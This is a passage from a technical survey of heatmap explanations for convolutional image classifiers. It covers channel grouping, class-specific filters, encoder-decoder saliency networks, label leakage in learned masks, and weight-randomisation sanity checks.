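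AlexNet was split across two graphics cards, which divided its first two layers into two separate branches. After training, one branch held black-and-white edge filters and the other held colour filters for coarse patterns, although nothing in the training required this. In *Branch Specialization*, Voss and colleagues (2021) report that the same division appears every time AlexNet is trained from scratch, in other networks with a split first layer, and when the training data is photographs of places instead of ImageNet. AlexNet's later layers seem to contain dozens of small clusters, each in one branch, but Voss and colleagues cannot easily rule out that these patterns are noise.

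The best numbers come from InceptionV1 (also called GoogLeNet), which has nine blocks of four parallel branches. These aren't grouped convolutions in the strict sense, because every branch receives the full output of the previous block, but the branches exchange no information until the block ends. In one early block, the branch with 5 × 5 filters has 32 of the 256 units and contains all 9 detectors of black-and-white versus colour. In the next block, the 5 × 5 branch has 96 of the 480 units and contains all 30 features related to curves. If features were assigned to branches at random, the probability would be about (1/8)⁹, or 7 in a billion, for the first result and about (1/5)³⁰, or 1 in 10²¹, for the second. The first result would be unlikely to be due to chance even if someone had searched a thousand families of features to find it.

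Filter size might be a better explanation. The 5 × 5 branches are the smallest in their blocks but have the largest filters, which may suit curves or colour contrasts whether or not the layer has branches. Voss and colleagues reply that the two blocks are adjacent and contain similar features, so if filter size alone were responsible, curves should also have appeared in the first block's 5 × 5 branch and colour detectors in the second's. This is a reasonable argument, though not a controlled experiment. AlexNet's two branches have filters of equal size, so the explanation does not apply there.

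Branches might create this structure, or they might only expose one that training produces anyway. Voss and colleagues tested this by examining the first two convolutional layers of InceptionV1, which have no branches. They applied a singular value decomposition to the absolute values of the weights between the layers to find the main patterns in how the filters connect. The strongest pattern separated colour from black and white, and the next seemed to separate fine detail from coarse. They then built a small network with four branches in the first layer, and its branches divided by both colour and fineness. In the earliest layers, branches therefore appear to reveal a division that exists without them. The test doesn't cover the later layers, so it doesn't show how the curve branch arose.

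A branch for colour or curves still isn't tied to a class. But in a network with global average pooling and one linear layer, such as GoogLeNet, the class activation map splits exactly into one partial map per group of last-layer channels:

$$M_c=\sum_{g}\Big(\sum_{k\in g} w_k^c A^k\Big).$$

This holds for any division of the channels, even a random one, so the partial maps are informative only if the groups are meaningful.

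### A group for each class

The tidiest meaning a group could have is a class. Let $K_c$ be the set of channels that belong to class *c*, and suppose that every other channel has a weight of zero for this class. Then

$$S_c=\sum_{k\in K_c} w_k^c\,\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}A^k_{ij}+b_c,\qquad M_c=\sum_{k\in K_c} w_k^c A^k.$$

The class's map is the sum over its own group, and deleting another class's group changes neither the map nor the score. It does change the probability, because softmax computes that from the scores of all classes. The network of Lin and colleagues is the extreme case, with one last-layer feature map per class.

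In the bar-and-step network, both classes use both channels, so separate groups would require a second copy of each channel. One pair would have weights of 3 and 3 for "bar", and the other would have weights of 6 and −6 for "step". Every row of the heatmaps would still be 3 0 3 for "bar" and 6 0 −6 for "step". But each raw feature map would belong to one class, so a viewer could tell which class it was for without looking up any weights.

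Earlier layers still mix the classes. Suppose an early channel *B* responds to fur, and the last layer has one channel for "cat", $A^1=2B$, and one for "dog", $A^2=B$. The two groups don't overlap, but if *B* is 1 on both animals in a photograph, the map for "cat" is 2 on both the cat and the dog. Separating the classes completely would require grouped convolutions from the pixels upwards. Each class would then have its own small network, and the classes could no longer share edge and texture detectors.

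### Training channels to serve one class

Liang, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Training Interpretable Convolutional Neural Networks by Differentiating Class-specific Filters*, let the network work out the groups during training. They add a table of gates *G* with a value between 0 and 1 for every pair of class and last-layer channel. In some rounds of training, the network multiplies each feature map by its gate for the image's correct class before classifying. For a photograph labelled "cat", a channel with a gate of 1 passes unchanged and a channel with a gate of 0 disappears, so the remaining channels have to be enough to recognise the cat. In its simplest form, the loss is

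$$L=\text{CE}(y,\hat y)+\lambda_1\,\text{CE}(y,\hat y^{G})+\lambda_2\max\big(0,\|G\|_1-T\big).$$

Here *y* is the correct class, $\hat y$ is the ordinary prediction and $\hat y^{G}$ is the gated one. CE is the cross-entropy, the usual training loss, which is small when the correct class has a high probability. The last term penalises the gates if their sum exceeds a budget *T*. Each channel must have a gate of 1 for at least one class, but similar classes may share channels. Liang and colleagues alternate between the two paths because the gated path produces much weaker gradients. On CIFAR-10, they use the gated path in one round out of three. They discard the gates after training.

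They report an accuracy of 91.9% on CIFAR-10, compared with 91.7% for ordinary training. When they removed the channels with a gate above 0.5 for "plane", the network could no longer recognise planes. An ordinary network could still recognise planes after they removed the tenth of its channels that responded most to them.

Heatmaps also matched the objects more closely. In a ResNet-152 trained on six kinds of animal, the average overlap between the class activation map and the object rose from 0.37 to 0.40 for cats, and the overlap for a single channel's feature map rose from 0.38 to 0.47. The larger gain for single channels makes sense because a class activation map already gives little weight to channels for other classes. However, the two networks also differed in how many layers were frozen during training, so the gates may not explain all of the improvement.

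In *PICNN*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2024) replace the gates with probabilities. If a channel has a probability of 0.7 for "cat", the network keeps it for about seven in ten cat images and sets its feature map to zero for the rest. The same classifier scores both the full and the reduced set of maps, and the training loss is the cross-entropy for the full set plus twice the cross-entropy for the reduced set. Random sampling has no gradient, so Guo and colleagues write each sample as the probability plus a constant (1 = 0.7 + 0.3 for a kept channel) and ignore the constant in the backward pass.

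They also found that if the correct label determines which channels stay open, the classifier can learn to predict the label from the pattern of open channels, without using the image. In their experiment, the loss on the reduced set quickly fell to zero. They therefore choose the channels using a label drawn from the network's own prediction. Liang and colleagues' gates use the correct label, so their network could learn the same shortcut.

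Guo and colleagues tested ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with all channels, with only the class's group of channels, and with all the other channels but not that group. For the ordinary network, they assigned channels to classes at random.

| | All channels | Only the class's group | All except the class's group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 95.2% | 58.8% | 95.0% |
| Class-specific gates | 83.0% | 50.5% | 65.9% |
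| PICNN | 95.1% | 94.8% | 33.3% |

The gates did much worse here than in the original experiments, lowering accuracy by 12 percentage points, which suggests that the method is sensitive to the network or the training settings. PICNN loses almost no accuracy, and the last column shows that the network depends on the groups. The middle column is weaker evidence, because the open channels still reveal which class the network has predicted. Accuracy with only the class's group can also be high when the network hardly needs that group. With a different sampling scheme, it was 94.6%, but removing the group still left 91.0%.

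PICNN loses more accuracy as the number of classes grows. Accuracy fell from 75.5% to 72.4% on a set of photographs with 100 classes and from 61.9% to 55.5% on one with 200. PICNN also failed to make the groups more necessary in a DenseNet-121 trained on six animals. Guo and colleagues suspect that this network's many direct connections from early layers fill the last layer with simple patterns that are not specific to any class.

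They also drew Grad-CAM maps from separate groups. For PICNN, the map from the class's own group sometimes covered more of a cat's body or a horse's head than the full map did, while the map from the remaining channels mostly highlighted meadow and road. For the ordinary and gated networks, the choice of group made little visible difference. These results come from judging a few pictures by eye, but they are consistent with the removal test.

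### Groups for parts and concepts

A class is a coarse label for a channel. A viewer may prefer to know that one group responds to heads and another to the sky. Shen, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Compositional Convolutional Neural Networks*, train for this without any labels for parts. They define the similarity $s_{ij}$ of two channels as the correlation between their feature maps over the training images, plus 1, and minimise

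$$-\sum_{A}\frac{\sum_{i,j\in A}s_{ij}}{\sum_{i\in A}\sum_{j}s_{ij}},$$

where *A* runs over the groups and the last sum covers all channels in the layer. Take four channels in two groups of two. If all four have identical maps, every similarity is 2, each fraction is 8/16 and the loss is −1. If the maps agree within groups but are uncorrelated between them, each fraction is 8/12 and the loss falls to −4/3. The penalty therefore favours channels that agree with their own group and differ from the others. After each pass through the data, a clustering algorithm reassigns the channels. For networks with several classes, a second penalty encourages images of the same class to activate the same groups.

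In the resulting networks, an individual channel responds to the same part, such as a bird's head, or the same region across images. On a task with six animals, accuracy was 0.8 to 2.2 percentage points lower than with ordinary training in three networks and 0.5 points higher in a fourth. Shen and colleagues did not try more classes, because each class would then get very few channels.

Groups of this type could make a class map more informative than class groups do. If the last layer has one group for a cow's head and another for the grass, the partial maps show how much of the score comes from each. It would then be easier to detect that a network relies on grass than with a single "cow" group, which could contain both.

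*Learning Interpretable Concept Groups in CNNs* (Varshneya, Ledent and colleagues, 2021) extends the idea to every layer. The method divides the channels into equal groups before training and adds penalties that make the channels in a group active in the same places, keep each channel's activity in one compact area and concentrate the weights in a few groups. The measure of disagreement between two channels is a soft version of one minus their overlap. If each is active in three cells and they share two, they cover four cells together, so the overlap is 2/4 and the disagreement is 0.5. The next layer still receives the channels of all groups, unlike in a grouped convolution.

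To measure the effect, Varshneya and colleagues compared channels with hand-labelled images and counted how many distinct concepts, such as objects or colours, had a matching channel. For AlexNet trained on photographs of places, the count summed over its layers rose from 130 to 185. The penalty that concentrates the weights was enough to raise it to 173, and the two penalties on where channels are active added only 12 more. With ImageNet, the total rose from 136 to 141. Varshneya and colleagues reported that accuracy fell by under 1 percent in each case, though in their own ImageNet results it fell by 1.2 percentage points for both AlexNet and VGG-16.

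### Bundling feature maps to save computation

All these training methods change the network, which is no help to someone who already has one and wants to explain it. Grouping the feature maps afterwards leaves the network alone, and its usual purpose is speed. Where Score-CAM needs a masked image for every channel, Zhang, Rao and Yang (2021), in *Group-CAM*, use only 32:

1. Compute the Grad-CAM weights and multiply each feature map by its weight.
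2. Split the channels into 32 groups of neighbours, add up the weighted maps in each group and replace negative values with zero.
3. Set the lowest 70% of the values in each sum to zero, rescale the rest to run from 0 to 1 and stretch the result to the size of the image. This is the group's mask.
4. For each mask, keep the photograph where the mask is 1 and fade to a blurred copy where it is 0. Run the result through the network and record how far the class score exceeds that of the fully blurred image.
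5. Add up the masks, using these differences as weights, and apply a ReLU.

The blurred copy avoids the sharp edges of a black mask, which could affect the score themselves.

Voss and colleagues note that in an ordinary layer a feature is as likely to be in one position as another. Neighbouring channels therefore have nothing in common, and Group-CAM's groups are arbitrary mixtures. Within each group, the gradient still determines how bright one channel's region is relative to another's, and the forward passes only set the balance between groups. A saturated channel, whose gradient is zero, contributes nothing to its group's mask, so Group-CAM keeps a fault of Grad-CAM that masking was meant to avoid.

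Adding more groups has limited benefit. On 5,000 images, the insertion score (higher is better) rose from 61.7 with one group to 65.5 with 32, but only to 65.8 with 256. The deletion score (lower is better) didn't improve, at 11.2 with one group and 11.3 with 32.

*Cluster-CAM* avoids arbitrary groups by putting similar feature maps together with a clustering algorithm. It averages the maps in each cluster, masks the image with each average and records the class scores. The heatmap combines only the clusters with the highest and lowest scores:

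$$L^c=\beta F_{\text{highest}}-(1-\beta)F_{\text{lowest}},$$

where β is between 0 and 1. With six clusters, this takes six masked images. The table shows each method beside Score-CAM as measured in the same paper.

| | Group-CAM | Score-CAM in that paper | Cluster-CAM | Score-CAM in that paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masked images | 32 | One per channel | 6 | 256 |
| Seconds per image | 0.09 | 2.46 | 0.38 | 4.65 |
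| Insertion | 56.8 | 55.1 | 39.1 | At most 36.3 |
| Deletion | 12.3 | 11.5 | 5.4 | 8.3 |

Score-CAM's results differ so much between the two papers that only comparisons within a paper are meaningful. Both papers show clear time savings. Group-CAM does better than Score-CAM at insertion and worse at deletion, although Zhang and colleagues write that only XRAI does better than Group-CAM at deletion. In their table, XRAI has the worst deletion score.

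Cluster-CAM does better on both measures, but its formula is a strange way to represent a network's decision. Suppose three clusters score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6. The method subtracts the third from the first and leaves out the second, which scored almost as high as the first. The third counts as evidence against the class even though the network gave it a fairly high score. In a photograph of a guenon monkey, the map marks only the forehead and subtracts the face. According to the paper, this is because a black face suggests a different monkey, the langur. That may be right, but the map can't confirm it, because the method always subtracts the lowest-scoring cluster. The paper also acknowledges that users must carefully adjust the number of clusters and one other setting for different objects.

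*Ablation-CAM++* (Salama, Adly and Torki, 2022) modifies Ablation-CAM to assess groups of feature maps instead of single ones. This saves time and can also make the weights more accurate. In the earlier example of two redundant channels, Ablation-CAM gave both a weight of zero, although removing them together lowers the score from 1 to 0. A group that contains both channels gets a weight that reflects this drop, but if they are in separate groups, each group still gets a weight of zero. Since redundant channels tend to have similar maps, grouping by similarity should help more than grouping by position.

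Clusters can also serve as explanations themselves. *Interpretable Network Visualizations* (2024) discards channels whose Grad-CAM weight is zero or negative, clusters the rest and shows one map per cluster. Each cluster's map is the weighted average of its feature maps, and its weight is the sum of their weights. For example, two channels with weights of 3 and 1 become one map, (3*A*¹ + *A*²)/4, with a weight of 4. Multiplying the map by its weight gives 3*A*¹ + *A*², so the weighted sum of all the cluster maps is the Grad-CAM map without the discarded channels. The viewer can see several patterns separately instead of in one combined map, but any error in Grad-CAM's weights remains.

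### Grouping and faithfulness

Grouping channels makes some claims about the network easier to test, but it can't by itself make a class map more faithful, because rearranging the terms of a sum doesn't change the total. Someone who claims that twelve channels carry the evidence for "cat" can delete them and see whether the network still recognises cats. A claim about 512 separate weights is much harder to test this way. Trained groups need this check too, because a penalty in the loss doesn't guarantee the grouping it is meant to produce.

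Passing the check shows that the output depends on those channels, but the pixels that activated them may still lie outside the bright area of their map. The maps also explain the retrained network rather than the one it replaced, as with the networks that Zhou and colleagues altered for class activation mapping.

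## Heatmaps drawn by an encoder-decoder

The methods above compute a heatmap from a classifier's activations, gradients or scores. Another option is to train a network, usually an encoder-decoder, to draw the heatmap. The encoder shrinks the image to a small stack of feature maps, and the decoder expands them into a map the size of the image. Researchers often call the expanding layers deconvolutions, but these layers learn their own weights, whereas DeconvNet reuses the classifier's filters.

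The decoder can sit in front of the classifier, on top of its features or beside it. This position determines what the decoder is trained to do, and therefore what its heatmap can show.

### In front of the classifier

Tavanaei (2020), in *Embedded Encoder-Decoder in Convolutional Networks Towards Explainable AI*, places an encoder-decoder in front of an ordinary classifier and calls the combination XCNN. From the image *x*, it draws a map with one channel,

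$$I(x)=\tanh(\text{Decode}(\text{Encode}(x))),$$

where tanh squeezes every value into the range from −1 to 1. The classifier receives this map instead of the image. Both parts train together with the usual classification loss, using only class labels, and the heatmap is a by-product of every forward pass.

Tavanaei tested XCNN on MNIST (70,000 handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet (100,000 photographs of 64 × 64 pixels in 200 classes). For the photographs, the classifier was a VGG-16 with a single input channel. The paper shows XCNN's maps beside those of seven other methods, including the gradient, guided backpropagation, DeconvNet and relevance propagation. Tavanaei judged by eye that XCNN and two methods related to relevance propagation located the objects best. However, the other seven methods were applied to an ordinary VGG-16, so the maps don't all come from the same network.

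Accuracy on MNIST hardly changed. Validation accuracy was 2.80 percentage points below VGG-16's on CIFAR-10 and 2.77 points below it on Tiny ImageNet. Tavanaei attributes these gaps to squeezing a colour image into one channel. Adding a 1 × 1 convolution, which mixes channels separately at each pixel, regained about 2 points on CIFAR-10 but spoiled the heatmaps. This is unsurprising, because the loss rewards correct classification and does not require a readable map.

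XCNN's heatmap is the classifier's only input, but it may still not show which parts of the image determined the class, because the decoder can compute each value in the map from a large part of the image. In the bar-and-step example, the decoder could draw a dot at the top left for every bar and at the top right for every step. The classifier would always be right, although the dots would not mark the edges that distinguish the two classes. Ruling this out would require changing the highlighted pixels in the original image and measuring the effect, and the paper reports no such measurement.

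The signs in the map have no fixed meaning either. Reversing the signs of the weights and biases in the decoder's last layer turns *I*(*x*) into −*I*(*x*), because tanh(−*v*) = −tanh(*v*). If the signs of the weights in the classifier's first layer are also reversed, the two changes cancel and every prediction stays the same, but red and blue are swapped in the map.

XCNN produces its map before the classifier computes any class score, so there is only one map per image. For a test photograph of a phone next to a beer bottle, a class activation map could show the evidence for each object separately, but XCNN cannot produce a map specific to the phone.

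Tavanaei supports the design with an argument from information theory, that the map carries more information about the label *y* than the image does:

$$\text{Inf}(I(x),y)>\text{Inf}(x,y).$$

This contradicts the data-processing inequality, which states that nothing computed from *x* alone can carry more information about *y* than *x* does. Take four equally likely images, two of cats and two of dogs. Each image determines its label, so it carries 1 bit of information about it. A map keeps this bit if it separates cats from dogs and loses it if it is the same for all four images, but no map can provide more than 1 bit. A map can make the label easier to identify by discarding irrelevant detail, which may be what Tavanaei had in mind.

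### On top of the classifier's features

*F-CAM* (Belharbi, Sarraf and colleagues, 2021) produces a full-size class activation map with a trained decoder instead of interpolating a coarse one. The classifier serves as the encoder. The decoder enlarges the classifier's last feature maps step by step and, at each size, combines them with earlier feature maps, which still contain edges and texture. An encoder-decoder with these shortcuts is called a U-Net. The decoder outputs two full-size maps, one for the object and one for the background, whose values add up to 1 at every pixel.

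Training needs no hand-drawn outlines:

1. Train the classifier and freeze its weights.
2. Compute the class activation map for the image's correct class and stretch it to full size.
3. Treat its brightest pixels as probable object and its darkest as probable background. Pick one pixel at random from each set and train the decoder to label both accordingly.
4. Add a penalty if neighbouring pixels of similar colour get different labels, and another term that pushes both the object and the background to be large.

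Belharbi and colleagues sample single pixels because many labels in step 3 are wrong, and they don't want the decoder to copy the coarse map exactly. For two pixels with object values $s_1$ and $s_2$ and similarity *w*, the colour penalty on the object map is $w\,[s_1(1-s_2)+s_2(1-s_1)]$. With *w* = 1, the penalty is 0.82 for values of 0.9 and 0.1, and 0.18 for 0.9 and 0.9. The decoder therefore tends to fill a patch of uniform colour and stop at its edge.

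On the CUB bird photographs, Belharbi and colleagues counted how often a box around the highlighted area overlapped the true box by more than half. Averaged over three networks, this share rose from 63.9% for plain class activation maps to 86.5% for the decoder's heatmaps. The plain maps are a weak baseline, since a fixed blob in the middle of every picture reaches 59.7%, but the gain is still large. The sampled pixels alone raised the share to 79.8%, and adding the colour penalty raised it to 83.2%. But when the class activation map misses the object, the decoder learns from wrong labels and marks the wrong place.

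F-CAM finds objects well, but its extra detail is not evidence about the classifier, because the classifier's scores play no part in training the decoder. If a classifier recognises a bird species by its red head, the class activation map marks the head, and the colour and size terms then spread the highlighted area over the body. The localisation score goes up, even though the classifier never used the body. Eshghi and colleagues note that high-resolution maps in general may suit pixel-level labelling better but are less clearly tied to what drives the model. F-CAM's object map also belongs to no particular class, so a user can't request a separate map for a second class.

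### Beside a frozen classifier

Dabkowski and Gal (2017), in *Real Time Image Saliency for Black Box Classifiers*, leave the classifier unchanged and train a separate network to draw masks for it. They define the smallest sufficient region as the smallest part of the image that alone lets the classifier recognise the class with confidence, and the smallest destroying region as the smallest part whose removal prevents confident recognition. For a photograph of seals, the sufficient region was little more than part of a whiskered face, which gave "seal" a probability of over 90%, while the destroying region was much larger.

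A good mask *M*, with values between 0 and 1, should do well as both. To hide part of the image *X*, Dabkowski and Gal blend in a replacement image *A*:

$$\Phi(X,M)=X\odot M+A\odot(1-M).$$

The mask network learns to minimise

$$L(M)=\lambda_1\,TV(M)+\lambda_2\,AV(M)-\log f_c\big(\Phi(X,M)\big)+\lambda_3\, f_c\big(\Phi(X,1-M)\big)^{\lambda_4}.$$

*TV* adds up the squared differences between neighbouring mask values, so it favours smooth masks, and *AV* is the mean of the mask, so it favours small ones. The classifier's probability for class *c* is $f_c$. The third term is small if the classifier recognises the class from the part of the image that the mask keeps, and the fourth is small if it doesn't recognise the class from the rest. With $\lambda_3=5$ and $\lambda_4=0.3$, the values for ImageNet, lowering the probability in the fourth term from 0.01 to 0.001 reduces that term by 0.63.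 Without the exponent, the reduction would be only 0.045, so training would push the network only weakly to remove the last traces of the object.

Fong and Vedaldi developed a similar method in parallel, but theirs searches for a new mask for every image, which usually takes more than 100 steps. A trained encoder-decoder needs one forward pass and handles over 100 images per second. Its training still uses the classifier's gradients. *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) points out that these gradients train the network to draw masks, whereas a saliency map uses the gradients themselves as importance values.

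Dabkowski and Gal's network is a U-Net that receives an image and the name of a class. When they always supplied the correct class, the network ignored the name and marked the main object. They therefore supplied a false class 30% of the time and, in those cases, applied only the penalty on mask size, which is lowest for an empty mask.

The other shortcut is a mask that exploits weaknesses of the classifier. In one example, an almost invisible mask stopped the classifier from recognising a tabby cat in a photograph. To make such tricks harder, Dabkowski and Gal chose a new replacement image each time, either a strongly blurred copy of the photograph or a random colour with noise.

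"Real Time Image Saliency for Black Box Classifiers" (Dabkowski and Gal, 2017) tested the encoder-decoder's masks by drawing a box around each one and counting how often the box missed the object in ImageNet photographs. The masks for GoogLeNet had an error of 36.9%, compared with 41.7% for the gradient, 43.1% for Fong and Vedaldi's method and 48.1% for class activation maps. A box in the centre of every image had an error of 46.3%.

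It is less clear how much the masks depend on the classifier. All three ImageNet mask networks started from the same encoder, a ResNet-50 already trained on ImageNet. The masks for GoogLeNet and ResNet-50 were very similar, perhaps because the two classifiers use the same evidence, or perhaps because the shared encoder could already locate objects. Dabkowski and Gal acknowledge that the mask network may have biases of its own. A CIFAR-10 version that started from random weights also drew recognisable objects, so drawing them doesn't require a trained encoder, but this doesn't show which explanation is right.

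Stalder, Perraudin and colleagues (2022), in *What You See is What You Classify*, train a mask network, which they call the Explainer, to draw one mask for every class in a single pass. It starts from random weights. The loss again has four terms:

- The *classification* term is small if the frozen classifier finds the correct classes in the masked image.
- The *entropy* term is small if the classifier is as uncertain as possible about the part that the mask removes.
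- The *area* term favours small masks, but also penalises a correct class's mask if it covers less than a set minimum of the image or more than a set maximum.
- The *smoothness* term penalises differences between neighbouring pixels.

Stalder and colleagues checked whether the masks are class-discriminative by applying the masks for different classes to the same photographs. The table gives VGG-16's average probability of "cat" for photographs that contain a cat.

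| Mask applied | Explainer | Grad-CAM | Dabkowski and Gal's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.8% | 72.8% | 72.8% |
| "Cat" mask | 60.6% | 43.7% | 72.6% |
| "Dog" mask | 6.3% | 9.0% | 59.2% |

The Explainer's "cat" mask keeps most of the evidence, and its "dog" mask removes nearly all of it. With Dabkowski and Gal's loss, the wrong mask leaves the cat easy to recognise. Stalder and colleagues combined that loss with their own network, so the column does not test Dabkowski and Gal's full method.

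Comparisons with hand-drawn outlines gave mixed results. For VGG-16 on the VOC-2007 photographs, the Explainer labelled 74.6% of pixels correctly and Grad-CAM 70.5%. On COCO-2014, an empty mask labelled 70.4% correctly, more than any of the methods, because most pixels are background. The Explainer had a clearer advantage in speed. After up to 12 hours of training, it drew masks for 210 photographs in 8 seconds, while a method that searches for each mask separately took almost six hours.

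Stalder and colleagues train the Explainer with the images' true labels, not the classifier's predictions. They argue that this helps with objects the classifier misses, but a mask for such an object can't explain the classifier's prediction. They report a few cases in which the strongest mask belonged to a class other than the classifier's top choice, and suggest that the Explainer may have learned to detect these objects better than the classifier. In other cases the masks followed the classifier's mistakes. For example, the Explainer marked a "bottle" in a photograph without one, and the classifier gave "bottle" a probability of over 60%.

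Masked images also differ from anything the classifier saw in training. Stalder and colleagues note that the classifier gives all classes relatively high scores for a completely black image. Training the classifier on masked images would fix this but would create a more serious problem.

### How a mask can encode the answer

Suppose a mask network and a classifier train together on handwritten digits. The mask network receives the whole image, while the classifier receives only the pixels that the mask keeps, with hidden pixels set to a special value that never occurs in an image. The mask network could learn to recognise the digits itself and keep only the seventh pixel of the top row for a 7, or only the third for a 3. The classifier then needs to learn only which position belongs to which digit, and it can be right every time from a single pixel, whatever that pixel's brightness.

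In *Have We Learned to Explain?* (2021), Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues prove that training favours such codes. If the image fully determines the label and there are no more classes than pixels, the best solution under a penalty on mask size keeps at most one pixel. They also find such a code in practice. L2X, a 2018 method that trains the two networks together, classified MNIST digits with 96.0% accuracy from one pixel per image.

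A code can also hide part of the evidence while the rest of the explanation looks sensible. Jethani and colleagues describe a model that predicts the risk of death for patients with chest pain. If a blood test for troponin, a sign of heart injury, is abnormal, heart imaging matters most. If the test is normal, a chest X-ray may be more informative. The mask can show the heart image in the first case and the X-ray in the second. The predictor can then infer the troponin result from which image is shown, so the explanation can leave troponin out.

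*Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage* (2024) calls these problems label leakage, where the choice of features reveals the label (as in the digit example), and feature leakage, where it reveals the value of a hidden feature (as in the troponin example). The authors knew of no earlier method of this type that could guarantee its selections were free of such extra information.

The risk depends on how the decoder is connected to the classifier. XCNN trains its two parts together, and its decoder can output any values, so it has even more room for a code than L2X. Its maps resemble the objects, but high accuracy doesn't show that they contain no code. Dabkowski and Gal use a frozen classifier, which can't learn a new code, although a mask could still exploit patterns the classifier already responds to, as in the tabby cat example. Jethani and colleagues criticise their method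 instead for giving the classifier unfamiliar masked images. F-CAM avoids the problem because its map never goes back into the classifier.

### Checks and remedies

To detect codes, Jethani and colleagues train a separate classifier, EVAL-X, on images in which each pixel has a 50% chance of being hidden. Because the hiding is random, the positions of the visible pixels carry no information about the label, and EVAL-X has to learn from their values. They then test EVAL-X on images masked by the method under study. A new classifier trained on those masked images would not expose a code, because it could learn the code too.

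Jethani and colleagues also propose REAL-X, which trains the mask network with a classifier of this kind, so that a code brings no benefit. The table shows each method's accuracy on MNIST with its own classifier and with EVAL-X. INVASE is another method that trains both networks together.

| | Own classifier | EVAL-X |
|---|---|---|
| L2X | 96.0% | 11.4% |
| INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% |
| REAL-X | 93.8% | 86.7% |

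L2X's 11.4% is barely better than guessing among ten digits. On chest X-rays, where the task was to recognise an enlarged heart, L2X fell from 75.0% to 54.0%. Two radiologists ranked the explanations for 50 of these X-rays and almost always put REAL-X first. Its average rank was 1.08, while the other methods averaged between 2.29 and 3.57. This ranking shows that the REAL-X masks contained what a doctor would look for. EVAL-X provides better evidence about codes, but its reliability depends on how well it classifies images with arbitrary gaps.

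Masks made from ordinary heatmaps can leak information as well. *Saliency Methods are Encoders* (2024) used small artificial datasets whose labels follow logical rules, hid the inputs that each heatmap method rated as unimportant, and trained new models on the rest. For rules based on "exclusive or", where the label depends on whether two conditions differ, the masks consistently leaked information through the inputs they blanked out.

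*Hide&Seek* (Ellinson, Afshar and Cripps, 2026) keeps joint training but changes what replaces a hidden value. Suppose a shop sells ice cream only on days of at least 25 °C, and a mask hides the temperature by setting it to 0. If the mask does this on every warm day, the predictor can learn that 0 means "warm", and the temperature appears unimportant on those days. Hide&Seek instead replaces the hidden temperature with one drawn at random from the data, which could be 10 °C or 30 °C and so doesn't reveal whether the day was warm.

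In artificial tests, one feature determined which of the others mattered. Hide&Seek and REAL-X marked that feature as important in 100% of cases (the median over 20 runs), and INVASE in about 51%. Hide&Seek took 5 seconds to run and REAL-X took 76.

The proof that Hide&Seek prevents codes assumes that the replacement values are consistent with the visible ones, but in practice Ellinson and colleagues draw each value independently. This still worked in their tests with strongly correlated features. Photographs are harder because independently drawn pixels look like static against a smooth sky, so a classifier could learn to locate the mask. Their only image test used small handwritten 3s and 8s. In the examples they show, only Hide&Seek and REAL-X consistently marked the left-hand arcs that distinguish an 8 from a 3.

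In *Spatial Attention Noise Masking for Causally Sufficient Interpretability*, Formby, Wang and Smith (2026) also put a decoder in front of the classifier, but theirs draws a mask instead of a new picture. A U-Net marks the regions to keep, and noise with the same mean and spread as the image fills the rest. A ResNet-18 trains on both the masked and the original image. Other loss terms encourage a sparse, smooth mask and similar internal features for the two versions.

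On ImageNet, accuracy was 68.0% with masked images and 69.8% with full images, compared with 70.2% for an ordinary ResNet-18. Masking reduced accuracy more on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, from 75.5% to 67.0%. When Formby and colleagues pasted ImageNet objects onto unrelated backgrounds, the masked version classified 60.0% of images correctly and the ordinary network 57.2%, which suggests that the masks remove some misleading background. Like XCNN, the network draws only one mask per image, whatever the class.

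Formby and colleagues write that the masks are faithful to the masked prediction "by nature", because the classifier sees nothing else. That was also true of L2X, whose classifier saw only a single pixel. They also train the mask and the classifier together, and noise that fills a region leaves its outline visible, so the shape of the mask could encode the label. They compare the masks with occlusion maps for predictions on full images, and the masks score slightly better on insertion (57.5 against 57.2) and on deletion (16.0 against 18.7). But the classifier in that comparison had trained on images with the same kind of noise, so it could also have learned to read the label from the mask's shape. They report no test like EVAL-X, which would replace that classifier with one trained on randomly placed noise.

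## Does the map change when the network's weights are randomised?

The best-known check for heatmaps computed from the classifier itself, rather than drawn by a trained decoder, is to replace the classifier's weights with random numbers. The randomised network has learned nothing, so if its heatmap looks the same as the trained network's, the heatmap can't show what the trained network learned.

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, which uses "saliency map" for every type of heatmap, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed two randomisation tests. In the first, they replaced the weights in the last layer of a trained network with random values and redrew the heatmap, then did the same for the layer below, and so on down to the first layer. They also randomised one layer at a time, with similar results. In the second test, they shuffled the training labels, so that a picture of a 3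 might be labelled 7, and trained a new network until it had memorised more than 95% of the wrong labels. Such a network does no better than chance on new images. They then compared its heatmaps with those of a network trained on the correct labels.

They compared heatmaps using four measures. The first two are Spearman rank correlations, computed with and without the signs of the values. Spearman correlation compares how the maps rank the pixels, and is 1 if the order is the same and about 0 if the two are unrelated. The third, the structural similarity index (SSIM), compares small patches in brightness, contrast and pattern, and is 1 for identical maps. The fourth compares the directions of edges. As a calibration, they compared gradient maps with random noise, and all the measures were within 0.002 of zero.

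### Which methods passed

The main experiment randomised the weights of Inception v3, a network trained on ImageNet, in 17 steps. Gradient maps and Grad-CAM maps changed, while those from guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM did not. Results were similar in the test with shuffled labels, where gradient maps changed substantially and Grad-CAM maps became more disconnected, but guided backpropagation still marked most of the digit. Adebayo and colleagues compare the failing methods to an edge detector, which produces similar pictures without using a network.

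However, whether Grad-CAM passes this test depends on the similarity measure. By SSIM on Inception v3, its maps changed about as little as those of the two methods that failed. This may be because Grad-CAM maps are smooth and have large blank areas, which makes many patches match regardless of the weights.

In the maps from Integrated Gradients and from the product of gradient and pixel value, a bird was still recognisable after several blocks of the network had been randomised. The rank correlation was also still high when signs were ignored, but with signs included it fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised. The bar image shows why. Each row is 1 1 0 0 0 0 1 1, so multiplying it by any gradient, even a random one, leaves zeros in the middle four columns. The outline of the bar therefore comes from the image, and the network determines only the signs and sizes of the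 other values.

In *When Explanations Lie*, Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019) randomised VGG-16 and ResNet-50 from the top and found that DeconvNet's maps did not depend on the weights of the later layers. Later papers sometimes credit Adebayo and colleagues with showing that DeconvNet fails, but they did not test it.

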